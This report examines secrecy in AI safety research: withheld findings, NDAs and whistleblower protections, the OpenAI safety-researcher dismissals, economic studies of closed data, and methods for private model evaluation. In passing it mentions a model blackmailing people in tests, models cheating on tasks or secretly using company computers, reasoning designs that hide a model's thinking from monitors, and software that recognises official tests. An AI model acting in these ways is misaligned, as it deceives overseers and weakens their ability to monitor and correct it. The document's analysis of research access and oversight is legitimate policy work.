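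The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects, including persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial uses. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these, compared with 6% of the universities'.

These figures don't measure secrecy, because a company with no papers on persuasion may have studied it and withheld the results, or may never have studied it. The universities' share was nearly as low, although they have much less commercial reason to hide such work, so lack of interest or data probably explains a good part of the gap. The count also left out system cards, in which companies publish many of their test results.

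Strauss and colleagues give better evidence of a problem by listing what only the companies hold: records of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data used for further training and the results of internal tests. University researchers can't easily study how a chatbot persuades its users without seeing the conversations.

### Hoarding, or lack of time

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. It suggests several reasons why a company might do this:

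- Business customers want safe and reliable models, so a company may not want rivals to copy its methods.
- A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful.
- If governments tighten the rules, a company that already has the necessary methods can comply first.
- A safeguard may work but be too expensive to use, and publishing it would invite people to ask why the company doesn't use it.
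- Announcing an unsolved danger is bad publicity. Anthropic drew hostile coverage when it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests.

The first two reasons apply more to everyday reliability than to catastrophe. A business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of human extinction, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people. The distinction isn't always clear, because a model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own purposes both inconveniences the customer and warns of something worse.

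Companies may also leave safety research unpublished for more innocent reasons. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a team under pressure may prefer to use a finding in its own models. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper, even if they add up to a lot. Some results would help people build more powerful AI or break through safeguards, and some early findings might cause a false alarm. The post's author thought such reasons probably accounted for most unpublished safety research, and was much more confident that companies withheld some work than about why they did.

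If lack of time is the obstacle, companies should be happy to let staff post rough notes, and making publication easier should bring out a lot of work, whereas a company that is hoarding would still refuse to let them. Lack of time can't explain why communications staff objected to papers that researchers had already written. The accounts of these objections are evidence of a commercial motive, although they suggest fear of embarrassment more than a plan to keep a useful safeguard from rivals.

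The closest direct evidence of that second motive comes from self-driving cars. Interviewees in *My Precious Crash Data* regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge. One called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to reach the market. Another guessed that everybody hoped to have the only dataset with "all the secret information". Interviewees also worried that the way a company collected, stored and labelled its data might reveal how its AI worked.

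The comparison probably overstates AI companies' motive to keep safety knowledge to themselves. A developer of self-driving cars has to show that its cars are safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge leads almost directly to sales. AI companies have faced much weaker requirements. The interviews were also about crash data, which is expensive to collect and hard for a rival to reproduce, whereas a rival might rediscover a safety method in a few months. If governments began to require proof of safety before release, AI companies would have more reason to do safety research but also more reason to keep it private.

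The possible benefits of hoarding safety work are a poor argument for secrecy, because a company that can't copy its rivals' safeguard may do without it. The benefits arise if the company builds its own safety team instead. That team may understand the methods better, and staffing it leaves fewer people for making models more powerful.

### Researchers without access

Outside researchers who don't know what companies have done can either risk repeating it or avoid the topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 10 if no company has done it and 2 if one has. A university team that thinks there is a 60% chance a company has done it expects a value of 5.2, so it chooses a safer project worth 6. If no company has done the work, the field loses 4, and every other team that reasons the same way also leaves the project undone. The Frontier Model Forum can help its members with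 this problem, but it can't help the university team.

Repeating a company's private work can be worthwhile, because an outside team can publish its version, which lets everyone use the result and may expose a mistake in the original. But researchers would do this better if they knew there was an original to compare with. Companies that repeat the same private work waste more effort, because none of them adds to what the public knows.

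Some information gets out through conversation. A former OpenAI researcher said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps companies whose staff live near one another. Transformer describes AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area as sharing offices, friends and partners with people at the leading companies. A researcher in Montreal or Nairobi hears less of this, so formal secrecy probably disadvantages distant researchers more than well-connected ones.

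Secrecy also affects what work researchers think is worth doing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, and that some feel work without access to those models is less relevant. Transformer adds that this impression is partly mistaken, since access varies within companies and some employees report having little more than academics do. Still, researchers who have that impression have a reason to join a company and sign its NDA.

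More published papers would not remove this pressure. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department could afford. Many academics would find it more useful to run experiments on a company's model than to read about the company's own. But according to Strauss and colleagues, companies that offer academics such partnerships typically limit access heavily and require approval before publication.

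### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Employees who leave a company can normally criticise it as long as they don't reveal its secrets. OpenAI tried to prevent this by asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the practice.

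Under such an agreement, a former employee could be in breach for calling a published safety policy inadequate, even without revealing anything confidential. Outsiders might be reassured if ten people left without complaining, unless they knew that each of the ten could lose a fortune by complaining. The restriction matters especially when former staff move to government bodies or evaluators that assess their old employer.

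Being free to criticise was of limited use to staff whose most important evidence was confidential. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and, according to Computer Weekly, asked companies to:

1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
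2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. let current and former staff criticise the company openly;
4. not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request would have made a fairly narrow exception to ordinary NDAs. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once the anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

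OpenAI replied that employees already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board, and a safety committee led by board members and company leaders. It also said leaks could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States. That is a good reason not to publish technical secrets, but it doesn't explain why an employee shouldn't take them to a regulator. The channels OpenAI listed only let employees raise concerns with OpenAI itself, which was the signatories' main complaint.

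### What whistleblower law protects

California has since made part of this a legal right. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of frontier models from using a contract, including an NDA, or a threat of retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers.

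The protection depends on who is speaking, what about and to whom:

| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the same kind of role who has authority to deal with the problem |
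| Any employee, under older California law | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | No protection under either law | Nobody |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also fall into one of three categories: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. An engineer who finds a fault in a monitoring system may not know whether the harm it could cause would meet the threshold.

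SB 53 has several strengths. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can report it as a violation. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and report its contents to their directors every quarter. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

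LawAI found the penalties weak, however. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it more. The law also doesn't protect family members, which may deter people in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

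SB 53 also does little to inform the public. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports without names, which may show how many arrive. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside safety researcher. Officials are a sensible first choice for reporting dangerous information, but they need the expertise to understand a report and the power to act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law.

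Outside California, protection is patchy. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct, and that the federal law on reporting dangers covers only government employees. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff and contractors throughout the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

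### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint gives the fullest account.

The three had worked for some time to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that developers could still use it to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without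 company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with him.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

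The table combines the accounts in Mint, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

| Issue | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext |
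| Leaks | There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not The Information's source |
| Outside contacts | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
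| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |
| Explanation | It generally keeps individual employment matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

Greenblatt also denied leaking confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

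OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke its policies, and the researchers could be right that they leaked nothing, because an employee can break a rule about how to send information without sending anything secret. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who had criticised it. To judge this, outsiders would need to know whether it had dismissed other staff for using Signal in the same way.

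Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because they removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed a leak. OpenAI could still say what kind of information it thought the researchers had mishandled. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, many outside observers believed the researchers, mainly because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in this case.

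OpenAI had given little public explanation for earlier dismissals too. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what information they were supposed to have leaked. Companies have to protect secrets, and explaining a leak in detail can make it worse. But staff who never learn what was forbidden will probably avoid sharing even what is allowed. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

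California's law would probably not protect the conversations with Greenblatt, who was neither an official nor a colleague. It might protect Balesni's warnings to the senior executive, if the executive had authority over him and he had reasonable cause to believe that the new designs posed a catastrophic risk. He would then have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

Clearer rules would help both staff and companies. When Anthropic gave METR access in October, it told staff to share information with METR's evaluators, except for certain categories such as model architecture. Employees there can check whether a subject is excluded before they speak. Korbak has called for companies to write such rules, which would also make a real breach easier to prove.

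The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups OpenAI signed up in November. Under Apollo's agreement, however, OpenAI learns of any employee outside the approved list who wants a substantive conversation with the evaluators, and after the dismissals fewer employees may want one. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

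On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. According to Constantin, they asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI could hardly promise to tolerate every disclosure an employee considers relevant to safety. But it could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence under an NDA and publish a conclusion on the most important question, whether the researchers had revealed anything confidential, without disclosing the confidential information itself.

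## What closed data and secret patents did to research in other fields

The evidence that secrecy slows AI safety research is mostly testimony, such as staff accounts of papers their companies held back. It doesn't measure how much research NDAs prevent. Economists have measured the effect of restrictions on research in genetics and wartime technology, where they could use records to trace which findings were closed, when they became open and what other researchers did next.

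### Paying for genes that would soon be free

The nearest parallel to paying for access under an NDA comes from the race to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998 a new company, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years. Both sides published incomplete drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued and by 2003 had independently sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

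For up to two years, some genes were therefore available only from Celera, which protected them by contract. Anyone could view the data on its website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to sell the data or pass it on. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish their results, so the terms were milder than many of the NDAs that AI evaluators sign. Drug companies reportedly paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, and universities and nonprofits paid between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to turn a gene into a commercial product also had to negotiate a licence.

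The buyers knew they would soon be able to get the same data for free. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn signed up anyway because "they didn't want to wait for it". Getting the data two years early was evidently worth millions to a large drug company, but that doesn't show whether the restriction also harmed everyone else.

### What the restriction cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. She counted the scientific papers that linked each gene to a trait or disease, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

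| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These raw differences exaggerate the damage. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams used the number of papers about each gene between 1970 and 2000 as a rough measure of its promise. Once she adjusted for this, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

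She also followed the same genes over time. When a gene left Celera's control, the number of papers about it rose in the first year and stayed higher. The increase was about 0.11 papers a year, which is large given that the average gene had 0.24. This comparison is more convincing than the first because the end of a contract doesn't change how medically promising a gene is.

Her last comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released its own sequences for 1,047 of them in 2002 and for the other 635 in 2003. A gene's earlier publication record did not predict its release year, so the date was probably close to random. The genes released in 2002 attracted extra papers that year, and those released in 2003 attracted them a year later. After that, the two groups drew similar numbers of new papers each year.

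The gap in knowledge did not close, though. In most years up to 2008, scientists still knew of measurably fewer links between traits and the genes released in 2003. Research that starts a year late stays a year behind unless it speeds up, and there was no burst of extra work on those genes. Williams could not rule out that each extra year under Celera's contracts caused the permanent loss of a year of research.

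Williams estimated from these comparisons that the restriction reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%. The loss to genetics as a whole may have been smaller, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could study others. The estimate also doesn't account for what would have happened without Celera. Many observers thought that competition from Celera had sped up the public project, and if so, patients may have gained overall even though the contracts held some research back. She suggested that paying Celera a lump sum to release its genes might have been better than letting it restrict them.

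### Researchers who stay away

Academic research suffered even though academics could use Celera's data and publish. Williams could not test the reasons directly, but her conversations with scientists suggested some. One scientist wasn't sure whether the ban on passing on data meant she couldn't share it with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to develop a product eventually and not wanted to depend on getting a licence.

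Companies that wanted a licence from Celera had a version of Arrow's problem, because they had to tell Celera their product ideas and Celera developed gene-based products itself. They also seem to have negotiated mostly after doing the research, when they had already spent the money and Celera could ask for more. A contract can therefore put people off work that it allows. An AI researcher who isn't sure whether an NDA covers an idea for a new test may be put off in the same way.

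Easing access terms can bring researchers back. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered laboratory mice covered by patents that the chemical company DuPont owned or licensed. DuPont at first tightly restricted academic use, but in the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health. The agreements gave academics a free licence, removed DuPont's claims on their later discoveries and made the mice available through a nonprofit supplier.

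A scientific paper first described each type of mouse, so citations to that paper give a rough measure of how much research followed. In a 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 of these papers, about a tenth of which described mice covered by the agreements. They compared the change in citations to papers on the covered mice after the agreements with the change for other mice over the same period, which removes the effect of any general growth in mouse research.

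Citations to papers on the newly available mice rose. Williams, citing an earlier draft, puts the increase at 20 to 40%. Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions citing a given paper for the first time. The new work also appeared in a wider range of journals and covered subjects that nobody had studied with those mice before.

Each agreement increased research mainly where the old terms had been the biggest obstacle, which makes the result more believable. Cre-lox mice had been hard for academics to get at all, and the agreement covering them mainly increased basic research. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed a separate licence to use them in applied work, and that agreement mainly increased applied research.

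Easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice either. This is modest evidence against the fear that people will stop producing useful findings if everyone else can use them.

To find out how much research its secrecy prevents, an AI company might ask the evaluators it already works with. The mouse study suggests that their answers would miss much of it, because most of the additional research came from people who hadn't worked with the mice before.

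### Secrecy by government order

During the Second World War, the US government made thousands of inventors keep their work secret. From July 1940, the Patent Office could issue secrecy orders for inventions in patent applications. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, under a later law, go to prison for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on subjects such as radar, codes and synthetic materials, then lifted nearly all the remaining ones on a single day in November 1945.

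Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass release to study the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others filed in the same year and field of technology, and checked whether the early secret patents did worse. He measured later invention by citations from other patents.

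Gross found no effect across all the secret patents. But among secret patents whose owners had no wartime research contract with the government, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original and faded in later ones. Gross took this to mean that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people had not permanently forgotten the ideas.

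This is weaker evidence about the effect of hiding information than it first appears. Patents began to list citations only in 1947, so Gross could not count earlier ones, although he found a similar pattern when he tracked new technical words. The secrecy orders also delayed patent rights and prevented sales. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from DuPont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946. Some later inventions may therefore have been lost because nobody could make money from the first one.

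Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Those that had a large share of their applications sealed in one field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was largest for small companies and those without government research contracts.

The contractors' secret patents showed no measurable loss of citations. Contractors could ask for permission to tell reliable outsiders, especially military suppliers, about a secret invention. If that is why their patents fared differently, it is evidence that sharing a finding with a selected few can preserve much of its value, as supporters of NDAs hope. But the government was also the contractors' customer, which gave them a reason to continue the work regardless of what happened to their patents.

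Gross also found signs that secrecy achieved its purpose. In his summary of the research, he gives "radar" and "fission" as examples of words that first appeared in secret patents. The use of such words in books and other patents rose sharply after the orders ended in 1945. This suggests that q, the first section's term for the share of harm that secrecy prevents, was fairly high. But enemy engineers may have had the same ideas without reading American books, and other wartime security measures were also in force. Gross did not estimate how much harm the orders prevented, so his results can't show whether the orders did more good than harm.

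### Why gene patents did less damage

Not every restriction reduces later research. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later scientific research or commercial investment. They used records of successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and matched the gene sequences in each to later work on those genes. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes could have hidden real damage, because the patented genes had looked more valuable beforehand and valuable genes attract more research anyway.

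Williams worked on both gene studies, so a difference in the researchers' general approach probably doesn't explain why Celera's contracts did harm and gene patents apparently did not. A more likely reason is that patent applicants have to publish a description of the invention in return for the right to stop others from using it for a limited time. Scientists can read the description, discuss it with students and look for mistakes. Celera's contracts forbade people from passing the data on, and an NDA usually forbids them from discussing the information as well.

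This explanation is probably incomplete. Celera let academics see its data for free, so they didn't lack the information itself. DuPont's mice were patented, yet research on them still increased when the terms became easier. DuPont had been able to limit who received the animals and what they did with them, which is harder to do with a patent on a gene sequence. Researchers' access to the material and their confidence about what they may do with it seem to matter most. On both points, the NDAs covering AI safety look more like Celera's contracts than like gene patents.

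### Would AI safety lose as much?

AI safety could easily lose more than genetics did. Celera's restriction had a known end, because the public project was going to release every gene by 2003. No public project can recreate the records of an incident inside OpenAI or the results of a test on a model that Anthropic never released. Some NDAs expire, but the company can still keep the information to itself afterwards.

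Delays also do more harm in a fast-moving field. If a finding about a gene were useful for 20 years and a finding about an AI model for two (both numbers are invented), a one-year delay would use up 5% of the gene finding's useful life and half of the model finding's. Some findings about AI stay useful for longer, such as the discovery of a general weakness in how developers monitor their agents.

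Researchers in a small field have fewer alternatives, too. A geneticist who avoided Celera's genes could choose from more than 26,000 others. Someone who studies the behaviour of the most capable AI models can choose from only a handful of companies, all of which restrict access. A small field is also less likely to have a second team working on the same problem.

The strongest reason not to apply these results directly to AI is that they mostly count a drop in research as a harm. That is reasonable for diagnostic tests, since a better test for an eye disease harms few people. But some AI research makes models more powerful or helps people misuse them, and preventing that research could be a benefit.

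Suppose that publishing a finding would lead to 40 new safety projects and 60 projects that make AI more capable, and that secrecy reduces both by a quarter. Secrecy then prevents 10 safety projects and 15 capabilities projects. It does good overall if the average capabilities project does more than two-thirds as much harm as the average safety project does good. Nobody knows whether that is true, and people's answers will differ widely depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Williams's 20 to 30% corresponds to the size of the reduction in this example, and isn't enough to judge whether the reduction is good.

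Secrecy probably reduces safety work more than capabilities work, though. The company that made the finding can still use it to build more powerful models. Its largest rivals can afford to rediscover it, and may hire someone who already knows it. University researchers and small safety groups are much less likely to do either. If secrecy prevents 10 of the safety projects but only five of the capabilities projects, each capabilities project would have to do at least twice as much harm as a safety project does good for secrecy to do no net harm. Gross's finding that small companies suffered most somewhat supports this worry.

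Government agencies with no product to protect decided what the wartime orders kept secret. Even so, imposing secrecy was much easier than ending it. A single agency could have an order imposed, but all four agencies that reviewed applications had to agree to lift it. One official described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" by leaving orders in place. The end of the war then forced a general review. By contrast, an AI company decides about its own secrets, often has a commercial interest in them, and faces no similar event that would make it reconsider them all.

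The lesson from genetics probably applies to ordinary safety findings, such as how well a monitoring method works or how often a model cheats. Spreading these findings does little harm, and restricting them is likely to put off people who would have used them well. The lesson is much less useful for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, where a single misuse might outweigh everything outsiders learned. The 20 to 30% figure is a poor estimate for either case because it comes from one company's contracts over two years, in a field with different researchers and incentives.

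### What a direct study would need

To measure the effect on AI safety, researchers would need a list of findings that companies had kept private, with the date each was made and the date it became public. They would also need some findings to have come out earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. Otherwise, they would face the problem Williams had with her first comparison, because companies may hold back their most valuable work and release the rest.

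Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay for "strategic" papers might offer such a case. If the company disclosed when its researchers finished each paper, economists could compare papers finished shortly before the rule began with similar ones finished shortly after. They could see whether outside work on the delayed topics caught up or stayed behind, as research on Celera's genes did.

Researchers could also study contracts whose confidentiality obligations expire. In one contract extract published by OpenAI, most of these obligations end after two years. Researchers could check whether evaluators started publishing on a subject when their obligations ended, and whether other people then took it up. They would need to know which contracts contained that term and when each one began.

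A company could also run an experiment. If 100 qualified research groups applied for access to a model and the company had room for 40, it could choose the 40 by lottery. Comparing the work of the winners and losers over the next few years would show how access affected their research. Giving half of the winners a narrow NDA and the other half a broad one would show how much the NDA's scope matters. But with only 20 groups under each type of NDA, this comparison would detect only large differences.

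Small numbers would be a problem for any such study. Williams had 1,682 restricted genes, and 3.0% of them led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. With 50 genes in each group, she would have expected one or two tests in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI safety researchers would probably need to combine records from several companies, or count something more common than finished safeguards, such as attempts to repeat an experiment.

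A study could not rely on citations alone, because it would then count a safer model and a more dangerous one as equally good results. It would also have to record errors that outsiders found, safeguards that developers adopted, and cases where people used a finding to make models more capable or to attack them. Sorting these would require judgement, since some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, belong in more than one group. Reviewers with different views about AI risk could classify each case independently, and the study could report how much its answer depended on who classified the cases.

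## Ways to share without a full promise of secrecy

Several arrangements narrower than a broad NDA would protect much of the same information and might deter fewer researchers than Celera's contracts did. Some rely on a limited promise from the company. Others use summaries, special hardware or locked rooms to make leaks difficult, so they depend less on the researcher's silence.

### Promises not to sue

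Anyone with an account can test a public AI model, but a company's terms of service may forbid some of the most useful tests, such as trying to get dangerous answers out of it. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies often block safety research through such terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. A review of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protection for these researchers.

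In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues released an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts, even if their research exposed the company to criticism. According to a summary from the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

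A safe harbour protects researchers and lets them publish without signing anything, whereas OpenAI's bounties require silence about flaws in products that the public can already use. But a safe harbour doesn't give researchers access to a company's private records. They could show that a chatbot will help plan a cyberattack, but not how many customers had asked for that help or whether the company knew.

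Attackers might call themselves researchers to escape a ban. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting only people who follow established good practice, and making sure someone is always liable for harm.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI vets members of its testing network and decides who gets each project, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper behind the 2024 letter, calls such programmes an inadequate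 substitute because they include too narrow a range of people, have too little funding and aren't independent of the companies.

### Studying conversations without reading them

To learn how people really use AI, researchers need the companies' records, which are full of private conversations. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams study these records without showing them a single conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published in August, describes the pilot. Laboratories at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, and METR studied a similar number from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The method had four steps:

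1. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user was asking for.
2. Claude answered the questions for every conversation in a random sample.
3. Anthropic's software sorted similar answers into categories and dropped any category with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Anthropic's staff checked the categories, then gave the researchers a description of each one and the number of conversations in it.

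The teams signed agreements that let Anthropic review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out anything that would help people misuse Claude, and to check accuracy. Anthropic could not block a finding just because it was inconvenient.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's categories, covering 3% to 4% of the conversations, and told the teams why. Anthropic cut descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards but shared most descriptions of what they had tried to do. It also withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading, though the team could probably have judged that for itself.

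Anthropic then published the same data that the teams had received, so anyone can re-examine the Stanford team's finding that people gave Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of conversations. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic can't re-examine its findings this way. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed, though they did link one category to a popular open-source project.

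The results still depend on Claude's reading of the conversations, and nobody outside Anthropic can check that reading against the originals. The teams practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but its users tend to be more casual than those in Anthropic's data. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data. Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a fault in almost any conversation if the question requires one.

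The method is poorly suited to detecting rare dangers. Suppose the software drops categories with fewer than 50 accounts (an invented threshold) and 30 people in the sample got real help with a weapon. Those conversations would disappear from the results or end up inside a broader category. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially in response to the Imperial College audit. The higher minimum will protect users better but hide more rare events.

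For the pilot, Anthropic chose teams it already knew and left out data from business customers. It found the pilot slow and expensive, and hadn't decided whether it could run many more studies. For questions about ordinary use, though, the pilot released far more than a typical NDA would allow, with little apparent risk.

### A private test of a private model

In Anthropic's pilot only one side had secrets to protect, but often both the company and the evaluator do. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret because the company might train on them, deliberately or by accident.

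*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. It compares the problem with the Volkswagen scandal, in which some of the company's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and let the pollution controls underperform the rest of the time. The software relied on precise knowledge of the test.

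Evaluators usually send their questions to the AI company's servers, where the company could read them. The company may promise to keep no records, but the evaluator can't easily check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. This is a sealed area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to run a test inside one:

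1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint, so each side can check that the enclave is running what they agreed before sending anything.
3. The company sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
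4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, as long as the software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they have agreed should receive it.
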